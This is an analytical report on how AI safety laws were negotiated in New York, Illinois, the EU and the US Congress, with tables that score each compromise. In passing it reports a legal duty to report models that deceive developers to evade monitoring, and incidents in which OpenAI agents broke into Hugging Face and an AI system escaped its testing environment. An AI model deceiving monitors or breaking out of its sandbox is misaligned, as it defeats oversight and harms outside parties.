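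Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the RAISE Act. In *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), Gounardes argued for it by asking whether parents would let a child ride in a car without seatbelts or airbags. As passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) applied to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. They would have to publish a safety plan, adopt appropriate safeguards and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They could not release a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

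### The governor's counteroffer

Besides signing or vetoing a bill, a New York governor can negotiate "chapter amendments." She signs the bill as passed, and legislative leaders introduce a second bill containing the agreed changes, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. Hochul waited until December to begin negotiating. If she had done nothing by the end of the year, the RAISE Act would have died, according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

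Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* reported that Hochul's draft crossed out the whole bill, citing people who had read the draft. Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act ...* quotes a source who described her message as "Take it or leave it". A source also saw little difference between signing this version and vetoing the bill, because the large developers already had to follow the same rules in California.

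Both sides had put political pressure on Hochul. Leading the Future, the industry-funded political committee, began advertising that week against Bores, who was running for Congress, and one of Lapowsky's sources guessed that this had scared her. Bores had recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Her spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's own explanation, that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". This objection is about the drafting and doesn't depend on how likely a catastrophe is.

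Legislators then won back some of what Hochul had cut, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). She signed the June bill on 19 December. On 27 March 2026 she signed the amending act, S 8828, which repealed the June text before it took effect. The replacement, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, applies from 1 January 2027.

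### Scoring the provisions

In the table, 0 is Hochul's December proposal and 1 is the June bill.

| Provision | June 2025 bill | Hochul's proposal | Final law | Position index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 1 |
| What starts the clock | Reasonable belief | Confirmed incident | Reasonable belief | 1 |
| Reports of stolen models | If the theft raises the risk of harm | After death or injury | After death or injury | 0 |
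| Maximum first fine | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million | 0 |
| Maximum repeat fine | $30 million | $1 million | $3 million | 0.07 |
| Test for the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue | 0 |
| Distilled models | Covered above $5 million | Not covered | Not covered | 0 |
| Releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned | Not banned | 0 |
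| New office with power to make rules | No | None in California's law | Yes | Off the scale |

The repeat fine scores (3 − 1) ÷ (30 − 1), or 0.07. This relies on a report, mentioned by both Lapowsky and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, that Hochul wanted a flat $1 million fine. Measured in multiples, tripling the fine goes about a third of the way towards multiplying it by 30, since 3 × 3 × 3 is close to 30, but that is still well short of half. A law at the midpoint would have set a nine-day deadline and fines of $5.5 million and $15.5 million.

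The score overstates the advocates' clearest victory, which was on incident reports. The June bill would have given a developer 72 hours to report the theft of a model if the theft clearly increased the risk of critical harm. The final law, like California's, requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. Lapowsky wrote that Hochul's version required reports only after harm had occurred, and this is also true of the final law, with one exception. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, if the deception materially raises the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

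The change from computing costs to revenue exempts companies that have built powerful models but not yet earned much from them, though they must still publish basic facts about their models and report incidents. If they ignore these duties, the attorney general cannot seek the act's fines, which apply only to companies above the $500 million threshold. MultiState thinks both versions cover the most advanced developers, which is probably true today. The gap would matter if a well-funded start-up trained a dangerous model before it had many customers.

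A distilled model is a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that dropping distilled models "let China off the hook", because the Chinese company DeepSeek had reportedly used this technique. That seems overstated, because even the June bill, which included distilled models, would have covered such a company only if it had also spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

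Hochul's text was also stricter than the June bill in places. It adopted California's lower threshold for catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, instead of at least 100) and its duty to warn the authorities within 24 hours about an imminent danger to life. Both provisions are in the final law. They would score 0 because the law follows the governor's version, even though safety advocates would presumably welcome them.

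Her text also differed somewhat from the developers' position. Lapowsky's sources said it went further than New York's main technology lobby, Tech:NYC, had sought, and that the lobby preferred some of the June bill's wording. Other companies had asked for a bill closer to California's, according to Axios.

The new office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, isn't a midpoint between the June bill and California's law. The June bill sent reports to the attorney general and the homeland security division, and California sends them to its existing emergency services office. New York's office can write rules to implement the law and consider further disclosure requirements. Large developers must file ownership and contact details with it every two years and pay its costs. MultiState found no such payments in earlier versions of the bill or in California's law. If the office uses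 its powers, the law could become stricter without another vote, and a score based on the 2026 text would then be too low.

Legislators also changed some wording. California requires a safety plan to describe how a company "approaches" various risks, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" them. City & State considers New York's wording stronger. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, considers the two states' required plans identical. The difference may matter only if a court must decide whether a vague plan is good enough.

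### Why did so little land in the middle?

The eight scores average 0.26, but none lies between 0.07 and 1. One side or the other got nearly everything it wanted on each point. This pattern is steadier than the average, which depends on how the analyst divides up the law and would fall to 0.15 if the two points about reporting time counted as one provision.

This looks like a trade of whole provisions. Legislators kept fast reporting and gained an office, while Hochul kept her fines, her revenue test and developers' freedom to release models. No published account describes an explicit swap, however, and the two sides may have settled each point separately. Some points had no middle option, but the fines and the reporting deadline did, and negotiators still ended up at or near one side's position on each.

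One likely reason is that Hochul wanted New York's law to match California's. In a statement quoted by Andrews, she praised the law for "creating a unified benchmark" between the two states. A midpoint fine of $5.5 million would have done little for this purpose, because it would still have differed from California's. Bores, by contrast, wanted to show that states could go further than SB 53, and a deadline one fifth as long shows this more visibly than a slightly larger fine.

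The outcome also fits poorly with the simple model of veto bargaining. If California's law was Hochul's ideal and she expected developers to follow it whatever New York did, a veto would have given her roughly what she wanted, and she would have had no reason to sign anything stricter. But she did sign a stricter law. Perhaps she valued having a New York law that the state's own attorney general could enforce, or thought a veto would hurt her politically. Or she may have been willing to accept more than California's law all along and opened with a low offer. A test of bargaining needs dated evidence like her December draft, but the draft shows only what she asked for. She was evidently willing to sign something stricter, and nobody outside the talks knows how much stricter.

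There is even less evidence that anyone averaged expert opinion. Combining Ruiz's 10% with Holm's 0.1% would have given the governor no reason to choose exactly California's fine for a first violation.

### Changing the poles

The result looks worse for advocates when measured from the bill as Gounardes introduced it in March 2025. That version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), also required yearly independent audits and protected employees and contractors who reported serious risks. Legislators removed both provisions before June, so each scores 0 on a scale that begins in March and doesn't appear on one that begins in June. Losing the whistleblower clause may matter less than losing the audits, since Bores's office believed that New York's labour law already covered most of the same conduct, according to MultiState.

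The March bill capped fines at 5% of what a company had spent on computing to train its frontier models, and at 15% for repeat violations. By June, legislators had replaced these percentages with fixed caps of $10 million and $30 million. The caps are the same in both versions for a company that had spent $200 million, so the change raised the maximum fine for companies that had spent less and lowered it for those that had spent more.

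| Developers' pole | Advocates' pole | First fine | Repeat fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hochul's $1 million | June bill | 0 | 0.07 |
| Hochul's $1 million | March bill, company that spent $100 million | 0 | 0.14 |
| Hochul's $1 million | March bill, company that spent $1 billion | 0 | 0.01 |
| No law | June bill | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last row uses no law as the developers' pole, which is closer to what the bill's fiercest opponents wanted. The fines still score only 0.1, but the law as a whole looks much better for advocates. Measured from no law, the duty of large developers to publish safety plans and follow them scores 1. That duty isn't in the first table because Hochul and the legislature agreed on it.

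In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many ...*, the law professor Peter Salib (2025) urged supporters of regulation to make this comparison while the June bill awaited Hochul's decision. He was replying to critics who agreed that AI could cause disasters but found the bill vague or hard to enforce. Salib considered the bill "light-touch", because companies would choose their own safeguards, and warned that defeating it would probably lead to a worse law or none. No state had a law on catastrophic AI risk when he wrote, but California had one by December, so even a veto would have left the largest developers with rules to follow.

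### Who was satisfied?

Nearly everyone involved found something to praise. Gounardes told City & State that New York now had "the strongest law in the country". Bores said it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling". OpenAI and Anthropic also supported the result, but because they liked having similar rules in two large states. OpenAI's Chris Lehane still preferred a single national standard.

These judgments are compatible because they are based on different comparisons. New York's law is stricter than California's on reporting, repeat fines and oversight, but much weaker than the bill Gounardes and Bores got through the legislature six months earlier. Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, welcomed both states' laws but told Andrews they should be "the starting point, not the finish line".

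### Illinois brings back the audits

Illinois soon went further. Its SB 315 was the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Senator Mary Edly-Allen's bill passed the state senate 52 to 5 in May 2026, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* borrows from both earlier states. Like New York's March 2025 bill, it makes large developers "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit", a requirement that New York later dropped.

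| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fines, first and repeat | $1 million, $1 million | $1 million, $3 million | $1 million, $3 million |
| Safety plan describes how the company | "approaches" risks | "handles" risks, in detail | "approaches" risks |
| New whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audits | No | No | Yearly from 2028 |

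Illinois's audits may achieve less than New York's would have. New York's March 2025 bill banned releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the auditor would also have checked compliance with that ban. In Illinois the auditor mainly checks whether a company has published the required documents and followed its own safety plan, so a company with a weak plan could pass every year. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the audits confirm that companies comply "with their own standards".

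The audits were still the most disputed part of the bill. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network called them an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances as advocates say it's only the first step*). This isn't yet a strong objection because only developers with more than $500 million in revenue need an audit, but Kudon expects more companies to reach that figure as the industry grows. John Curran, the senate's Republican leader, made the better objection that nothing in the first draft would have stopped his next-door neighbour from working as an auditor.

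Legislators answered Curran by improving the audit clause instead of halving it. The final text requires auditors to have experience with experts in AI safety, forbids auditors and the companies they audit to have a financial interest in each other, and bans payments that depend on the audit's result. The Illinois Emergency Management Agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic and the advocacy group Secure AI all contributed to the amendments. The start date moved from 2027 to 2028, which gives auditors time to prepare and is still two years before the audits California had considered would have begun. TechNet, a trade group, remained opposed because there were no national standards for auditors to apply.

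SB 315 was itself a compromise. Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations*, reports that Edly-Allen had earlier sponsored a stricter bill that also required plans to protect children from chatbots. She dropped it after negotiators identified their "red lines". Anthropic supported the stricter bill, and both Anthropic and OpenAI supported SB 315, so a position index that treated all developers as one side would be misleading here.

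### One state's compromise, the next state's baseline

Kudon also complained that the audits broke a principle that three states would follow the same framework. His network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in New York in 2025, according to Lapowsky. A year later it was defending the framework that California and New York had adopted against something stricter, so the earlier compromise had in effect become the low end of the debate.

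If this keeps happening, state laws could pass the midpoint between California's law and the advocates' full demand without any state choosing to pass it. Suppose California's law scores 0, the full demand scores 1, and each later state moves a quarter of the way from the previous law towards that demand. The next three laws would score 0.25, 0.44 and 0.58. Companies that operate in all of these states would have to meet the strictest rule on each subject, so a weaker law elsewhere would give them little relief. Lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois together account for roughly 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026).

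Three states are too few to establish a trend, and an earlier compromise can also weaken a later law. When New York's legislature passed its bill in June 2025, there was no milder statute for Hochul to copy. By December there was one, and it replaced most of the bill. Illinois's bill was less exposed to this because its negotiators started from the two finished laws and argued about what to add. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI now promotes the shared framework as the basis of a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Jonathan Iwry of the University of Pennsylvania told Schweikert that such modest standards could lead to stronger ones or become locked in as the long-term norm. Congress could also end this series of state laws by preempting all three.

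## How did the European Union settle its rules for general-purpose AI?

European lawmakers settled their dispute by sorting AI models into two groups, an approach called tiering. The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts light duties on every company that offers a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT. It puts heavier duties on the few companies whose models took more than 10^25 computing operations to train. No company has to follow a rule halfway between strict and light regulation, although tiering looks like a compromise between the two.

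### How do three institutions agree on one text?

The European Commission proposes EU laws. The elected Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the 27 member states, must both approve them. Each adopts its own version, and then negotiators from all three institutions meet in private talks called trilogues. They work from a table that sets the three versions side by side, with an empty fourth column for the agreed text. This layout encourages a deal somewhere between the stated positions on each article.

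Spain negotiated for the governments in late 2023 because it held the Council's rotating presidency. Its note of 28 November, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), is unusually explicit about bargaining. The Council and Parliament disagreed in six places about how much say governments should have over later changes to the rules. Spain asked the other governments which points were critical to them and where they could give way, so that it would know "the room for possible concessions". It was preparing to give up some points entirely in return for others, as New York's negotiators seem to have done.

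If the talks had failed, the EU would have had no AI Act. Blocking a law in the Council takes at least four governments that together represent more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have nearly half the population, so they needed only one more government to block the Act.

### The dispute over foundation models

Governments had agreed on the Council's version in December 2022, days after ChatGPT appeared. That version covered general-purpose systems only if they might be used for high-risk purposes, such as sorting job applications, and developers could avoid the rules by prohibiting such uses. Parliament's version, in June 2023, went much further. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, Parliament wanted developers of all foundation models, as people then called them, to test their models with independent experts and reduce foreseeable risks to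 health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

By 24 October, negotiators seemed close to agreeing on tiered rules, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*. In November, the three largest governments, Italy, France and Germany, objected. In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), they opposed "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to publish a model card, a short document describing what a model can do, its limits and the results of any safety tests. There would be no penalties at first. The governments rejected a two-tier approach because they thought the risks lay in how people used AI, not in the technology itself.

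In October, Google's *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023) had similarly recommended regulating general-purpose systems only in high-risk uses and leaving the most advanced models to voluntary codes. By contrast, AlgorithmWatch's *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger* (2023) called it "highly irresponsible" for some governments to want generative AI exempted. Bengio, Hinton and others signed open letters against self-regulation, and Marcus's *Give me compromise, or give me chaos* quotes these letters at length. The signatories argued that only the original developer knows a model's training data and weaknesses, so a small company that builds a product on the model can't fix those weaknesses.

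Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after what *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes as a 36-hour marathon. The table compares the deal with the earlier positions.

| | Parliament, June 2023 | France, Germany and Italy, November 2023 | Spain's draft, 28 November 2023 | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | All models | Model cards for all | All models | All models, with an exception for open-source ones |
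| Duty to test | All models | Left to codes of conduct | All models | Upper tier |
| Duty to reduce risks | All models | Left to codes of conduct | Upper tier | Upper tier |
| What puts a model in the upper tier | No tiers | No tiers | 10^26 operations, 10,000 business users or an official decision | 10^25 operations or an official decision |

In the last ten days of negotiations, the two tiers moved further apart. Negotiators cut the threshold for the upper tier to a tenth of what Spain had proposed, which brought more of the largest models under the heavy duties. They also dropped the testing duty for models in the lower tier. The number of business users no longer put a model in the upper tier automatically, but became one of several factors for the Commission to consider. If negotiators had been averaging strict and light rules, the tiers should have become more alike. Perhaps they traded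 a wider upper tier for a lighter lower one, but no published document describes such a trade.

France, Germany and Italy received the deal coldly, according to a Euractiv report copied on cur.at. They did not block it, and Parliament passed the act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46. The Council approved it in May.

### Where did 10^25 come from?

Spain gave no reason in its note for choosing 10^26. Researchers had proposed the same figure in July 2023 as an example of a simple threshold for dangerous abilities, and California later used it too. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that trilogue negotiators considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26. The compromise text contained 10^25 by 7 December, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023).

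Where 10^25 falls in that range depends on the scale. A lower threshold is stricter, so 10^26 scores 0 on the position index and 10^21 scores 1. Subtracting the numbers themselves gives 10^25 a score of 0.9. Counting each factor of ten as one step puts it one step out of five from 10^26, a score of 0.2. Neither score is at the midpoint of 0.5, but the second scale seems more sensible because developers plan training runs in multiples.

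The official explanation for the threshold is based on what models can do, not on the probability of a catastrophe. *Recital 111*, part of the act's introductory reasoning, treats computing power as an approximate measure of a model's abilities. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* says the threshold is meant to capture models at least as capable as the most advanced ones so far. But negotiators apparently did not discuss whether GPT-4 or Google's Gemini would qualify, according to techcom.pages.dev's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, a rough copy of a TechCrunch report. They most likely wanted to capture the leading models in general and negotiated the exact number. Nothing published suggests that anyone derived it from estimates like Ruiz's and Holm's.

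This matters when the Commission updates the threshold, as the act allows. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year. A model as capable as one trained with 10^25 operations in 2023 would need only 1.25 × 10^24 in 2026. If that ability was dangerous in 2023, it is probably still dangerous, so the threshold should fall. But the threshold should rise if the aim is to single out the most advanced models and those now take far more than 10^25 operations. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that officials considered changing the threshold after DeepSeek attracted attention in January 2025, but they would first have to decide whether it is meant to identify dangerous abilities or the most advanced models.

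Google considered computing power the wrong measure altogether. Two models can take the same number of operations to train even if only one developer has tested its model carefully, and small models can imitate large ones. It preferred testing what models can do, much as regulators crash-test cars. CERRE (2025), a Brussels research centre, likewise warned that computing power may quickly become a poor guide to risk. For example, *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could and should put ESM3, a biology model, in the upper tier, even though training it took about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold.

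Still, the threshold has an advantage over testing, which can only measure a model that already exists. Developers know roughly how much computing power a model will take before they finish training it, and they must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that it will cross the threshold. The threshold is a starting point for scrutiny and need not be final, because the act also lets a developer argue that a particular model above it poses no systemic risk, and lets the Commission add a model below it.

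### Is tiering a midpoint?

Suppose 200 companies offer general-purpose models and 10 of them train the largest. Parliament wants rules with a stringency of 0.8 for all 200, and the three governments want 0.2. Splitting the difference would apply 0.5 to every company. Tiering instead applies 0.8 to the 10 companies that train the largest models and 0.2 to the other 190.

The tiered law's score on the position index depends on how companies are weighted. When all companies count equally, the law has an average stringency of 0.23 and scores only 0.05, which looks like a near-total victory for the governments. Weighting companies by danger raises the average to 0.74 and the score to 0.9, if the 10 largest developers account for 90% of the danger. Both scores are valid, since the first measures how many companies the strict rules reach and the second measures how much of the danger they cover.

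Tiering can therefore give both sides more of what they want than a midpoint would, if they want different things. Small companies avoid costly duties, while advocates get strict rules where they expect the most harm. One of the open letters estimated that rules for the largest models would cover fewer than 20 companies worldwide, each with over $100 million in capital. Marcus called tiering "the obvious and correct compromise", and Bengio thought an imperfect criterion was far better than no coverage.

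The solution works only if the threshold separates dangerous models from safe ones reasonably well. If ESM3 is as dangerous as its critics think, the lower tier gives it lighter rules than even a midpoint between the two sides would have.

Tiering also can't settle the disagreement between Ruiz and Holm, which is about the most capable models. Both could agree to spare a small start-up and still argue over whether the upper tier should require 180 days of testing or none. The act's upper tier is weaker than Parliament's original text. Developers in that tier must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against cyberattacks, but the act sets no limit on how much risk is acceptable.

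### The Code of Practice

Lawmakers left most of the details to a Code of Practice. The code resembles the codes of conduct that France, Germany and Italy had wanted, except that the law also imposes binding duties. A company may refuse to sign the code, but it must then show the Commission in some other way that it complies with those duties.

Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs drafted the code using comments from nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, governments and civil society groups. They published a third draft in March 2025 and the final version on 10 July, more than two months after the legal deadline and about three weeks before the duties took effect.

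The March draft removed large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that every upper-tier developer had to assess, but kept chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. This disappointed civil rights groups more than those worried about catastrophe. The final code kept evaluation by outside experts, which California and New York dropped. However, a developer can skip it if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if a search turns up no qualified evaluator.

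Companies didn't get everything they might have wanted either. Under Spain's draft of November 2023, regulators would have presumed that a company following an approved code was obeying the law. The Commission now says that following the code is a way to demonstrate compliance and may reduce a fine, but creates no such presumption. Meta refused to sign the code, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

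These changes again removed or qualified particular duties. The exceptions to the outside evaluation duty come closest to a midpoint, because they keep the duty but make it easier to avoid. How strict the duty is will depend on how often developers use the exceptions.

### The omnibus and the rules now in force

In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a law amending several others, after businesses complained about overlapping rules and red tape. Negotiations went quickly. Governments agreed their position on 13 March 2026, Parliament confirmed its own on 25 March, and the first trilogue took place the next day (Council of the EU, 2026).

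The talks then collapsed in April, mainly over rules for AI in machinery and medical devices, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May (Böcker and Strehlau, 2026, in *Digital Regulation*). Critics said Europe was caving in to Big Tech (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *EU Council, Parliament agree to water down AI Act*). The omnibus entered into force on 27 July.

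| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

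Negotiators set both new dates for high-risk AI at the latest the Commission had proposed, rather than meeting halfway, and kept the original schedule for general-purpose models. In 2023, France, Germany, Italy and Google had wanted the EU to regulate uses of AI and leave models mostly alone, but it is now enforcing the rules on models and has postponed many of the rules on uses. The omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office sole oversight of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

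The three governments got something like the trial period they had wanted. For the first year, developers had duties, but the Commission couldn't fine those who ignored them. The Commission's powers then took effect automatically, whereas the governments had proposed penalties only if companies repeatedly broke their commitments and a study then showed that penalties were needed.

Since August, the EU has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million, compared with $1 million under California's law.

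A large maximum fine may deter nobody if regulators can't find violations. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for upper-tier developers (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the act, wanted the office to use its powers more actively. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reported his complaint that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

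## How have compromises on AI fared in the US Congress?

Members of Congress have negotiated several compromises over catastrophic AI risk and state AI laws, but none had become law by early December 2026. One compromise, an exact midpoint between two positions, collapsed before the Senate could adopt it.

### Half of a ten-year pause

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year pause on state and local AI regulation as part of a large package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The Senate's version also lasted ten years. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, became a leading critic of the pause. On 30 June she and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who supported it, agreed to shorten it to five years. R Street, a think tank that favoured the pause, called the new wording "a reasonable compromise" in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. Blackburn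 then withdrew from the deal, and the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

If a ten-year pause scores 0 on the position index and no pause scores 1, the five-year deal scored 0.5 and the final result scored 1. Opponents could hold out for no pause because states would keep all their powers if the provision failed. Blackburn may have accepted five years because she expected the ten-year version to pass otherwise. Once enough senators opposed any pause, she no longer needed to concede anything.

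Shortening the moratorium also left a basic objection unanswered. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, a commentary from the legal research group LawAI, describes the moratorium as replacing state AI laws with "essentially nothing". Five years without those laws could be almost as harmful as ten. Suppose state laws would prevent $10 billion of harm over the decade, $7 billion of it in the first five years, before Congress passed its own rules. Halving the moratorium would then prevent only $3 billion of that harm.

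Blackburn gained little beyond the shorter term. The deal listed kinds of state law that would be exempt from the pause, including laws on child online safety and on unfair or deceptive practices. R Street thought the list only spelled out exemptions that already existed. Critics feared that it protected less than it seemed to, because a listed law would be exempt only if it did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

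The final vote probably exaggerates how unpopular the pause was. Cruz had allies in the Senate, but all except one of the pause's supporters who voted must have voted to remove it, perhaps because they saw it would lose.

### Trading state laws for federal oversight

The next attempt, a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, offered defenders of state laws something in return for preemption. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it on 4 June 2026. Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the moratorium and had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had long wanted more oversight of AI. She wrote that she joined him because of Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed officials in April. Bullock jokes that "everyone hates" the draft because it is such a genuine compromise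 between the parties.

Obernolte got a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. This followed the White House's March position that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

Trahan got federal requirements for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that these developers would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and could owe up to $1 million for each day of a violation. The draft would also give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*. The centre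 would license independent auditors to judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough.

Bullock considers these duties stronger than anything in state law. For example, the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for safety plans, whereas xAI has complied with California's law by publishing a very general one. He also expects federal regulators to manage auditors better than Illinois can. When companies choose and pay their own auditors, the auditors compete to cause the least trouble, so a regulator needs the power to revoke their licences.

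The draft's two sponsors traded preemption for federal oversight, which can leave both better off than meeting halfway on each. Suppose Obernolte rates preemption at +3 and federal oversight at −2, while Trahan rates them at −2 and +3. If Congress passes both in full, each sponsor gains 1 point. If it passes both at half strength, each gains half a point. If it passes preemption alone, as the moratorium would have, Trahan loses 2. Because the trade doesn't require agreement about the risk, Ruiz and Holm could each support it without changing their estimates.

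Others saw preemption as a bigger drawback. Brad Carson, the president of ARI, called it a "generational mistake", and his group ran ads against it in Trahan's state. Bullock thought the draft contained the best federal rules yet proposed but would do more harm than good as written. He worried mainly that it would block laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, when AI might be far more dangerous than it was when California and New York wrote theirs.

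He also expected courts to read the ban broadly. The Supreme Court once struck down a California restriction on selling certain pork because it worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only federal law could regulate. By the same logic, a state law that makes chatbot operators protect children could count as regulating development if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. Bullock suggested a narrower exchange in which Congress would override state rules on catastrophic risk and replace them with federal ones. He thought most AI safety groups would then support the bill or at least stop opposing it.

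### What changed in the FRONTIER Act?

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. It covers just one part of the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The table draws on the sponsors' statements in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, 2026), Bullock's analysis of the draft, and ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

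| Provision | June draft | FRONTIER Act | Had critics asked for the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws preempted | Those regulating AI development | Those on transparency, audits and reporting of catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Length of preemption | Three years | No end date | No |
| Test for the main duties | Revenue | Research and development spending | Not publicly |
| Whistleblowers | Protected if they report a violation of federal law | No way to report violations of the act | No, they had wanted more protection |
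| Dangerous models | Consequences of a bad audit unclear | Government can halt deployment | They had wanted clearer enforcement |

The FRONTIER Act's preemption probably has no end date, as ARI says. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that it would last three years, but that figure comes from the June draft, and ARI was commenting on how the new bill differed from that draft.

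The length of preemption is a poor measure of who won. On the scale used for the moratorium, where ten years scores 0 and no preemption scores 1, the June draft scores 0.7 and permanent preemption falls far below 0. But the FRONTIER Act moved much closer to the narrower exchange Bullock had proposed. Its sponsors accepted preemption of fewer laws for a longer time, and a state that mainly wants to protect children from chatbots could reasonably prefer that.

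Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsored both texts, credited researchers, experts and civil society groups with improving the bill but didn't say who had requested which change. Bullock had publicly asked for narrower preemption, clearer enforcement and better whistleblower protection, and Trahan's office had signalled that it might fix the last two. The sponsors seem to have acted on the first two requests, but they did the opposite on whistleblower protection. They may have wanted to leave that issue to a separate Senate bill from Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, but they give no reason in their published statements.

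Carson acknowledged that the sponsors had addressed some of his group's concerns, but he raised others. Preemption would begin immediately, while the market for federal auditors would take years to build, so Congress could cancel the audits that Illinois requires from 2028 before anyone was ready to replace them. Carson also objected that developers would decide for themselves whether the benefits of releasing a high-risk model outweighed the dangers. A company that sincerely believed Holm's 0.1% estimate could approve a release that Ruiz would consider reckless, and the government would have to step in afterwards.

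### After the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face the same month. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who sponsored the bill, said when it was introduced that an AI system had escaped its developer's testing environment "just this week". The sponsors had been working on the text since at least June, so the incident probably had little effect on what it contained.

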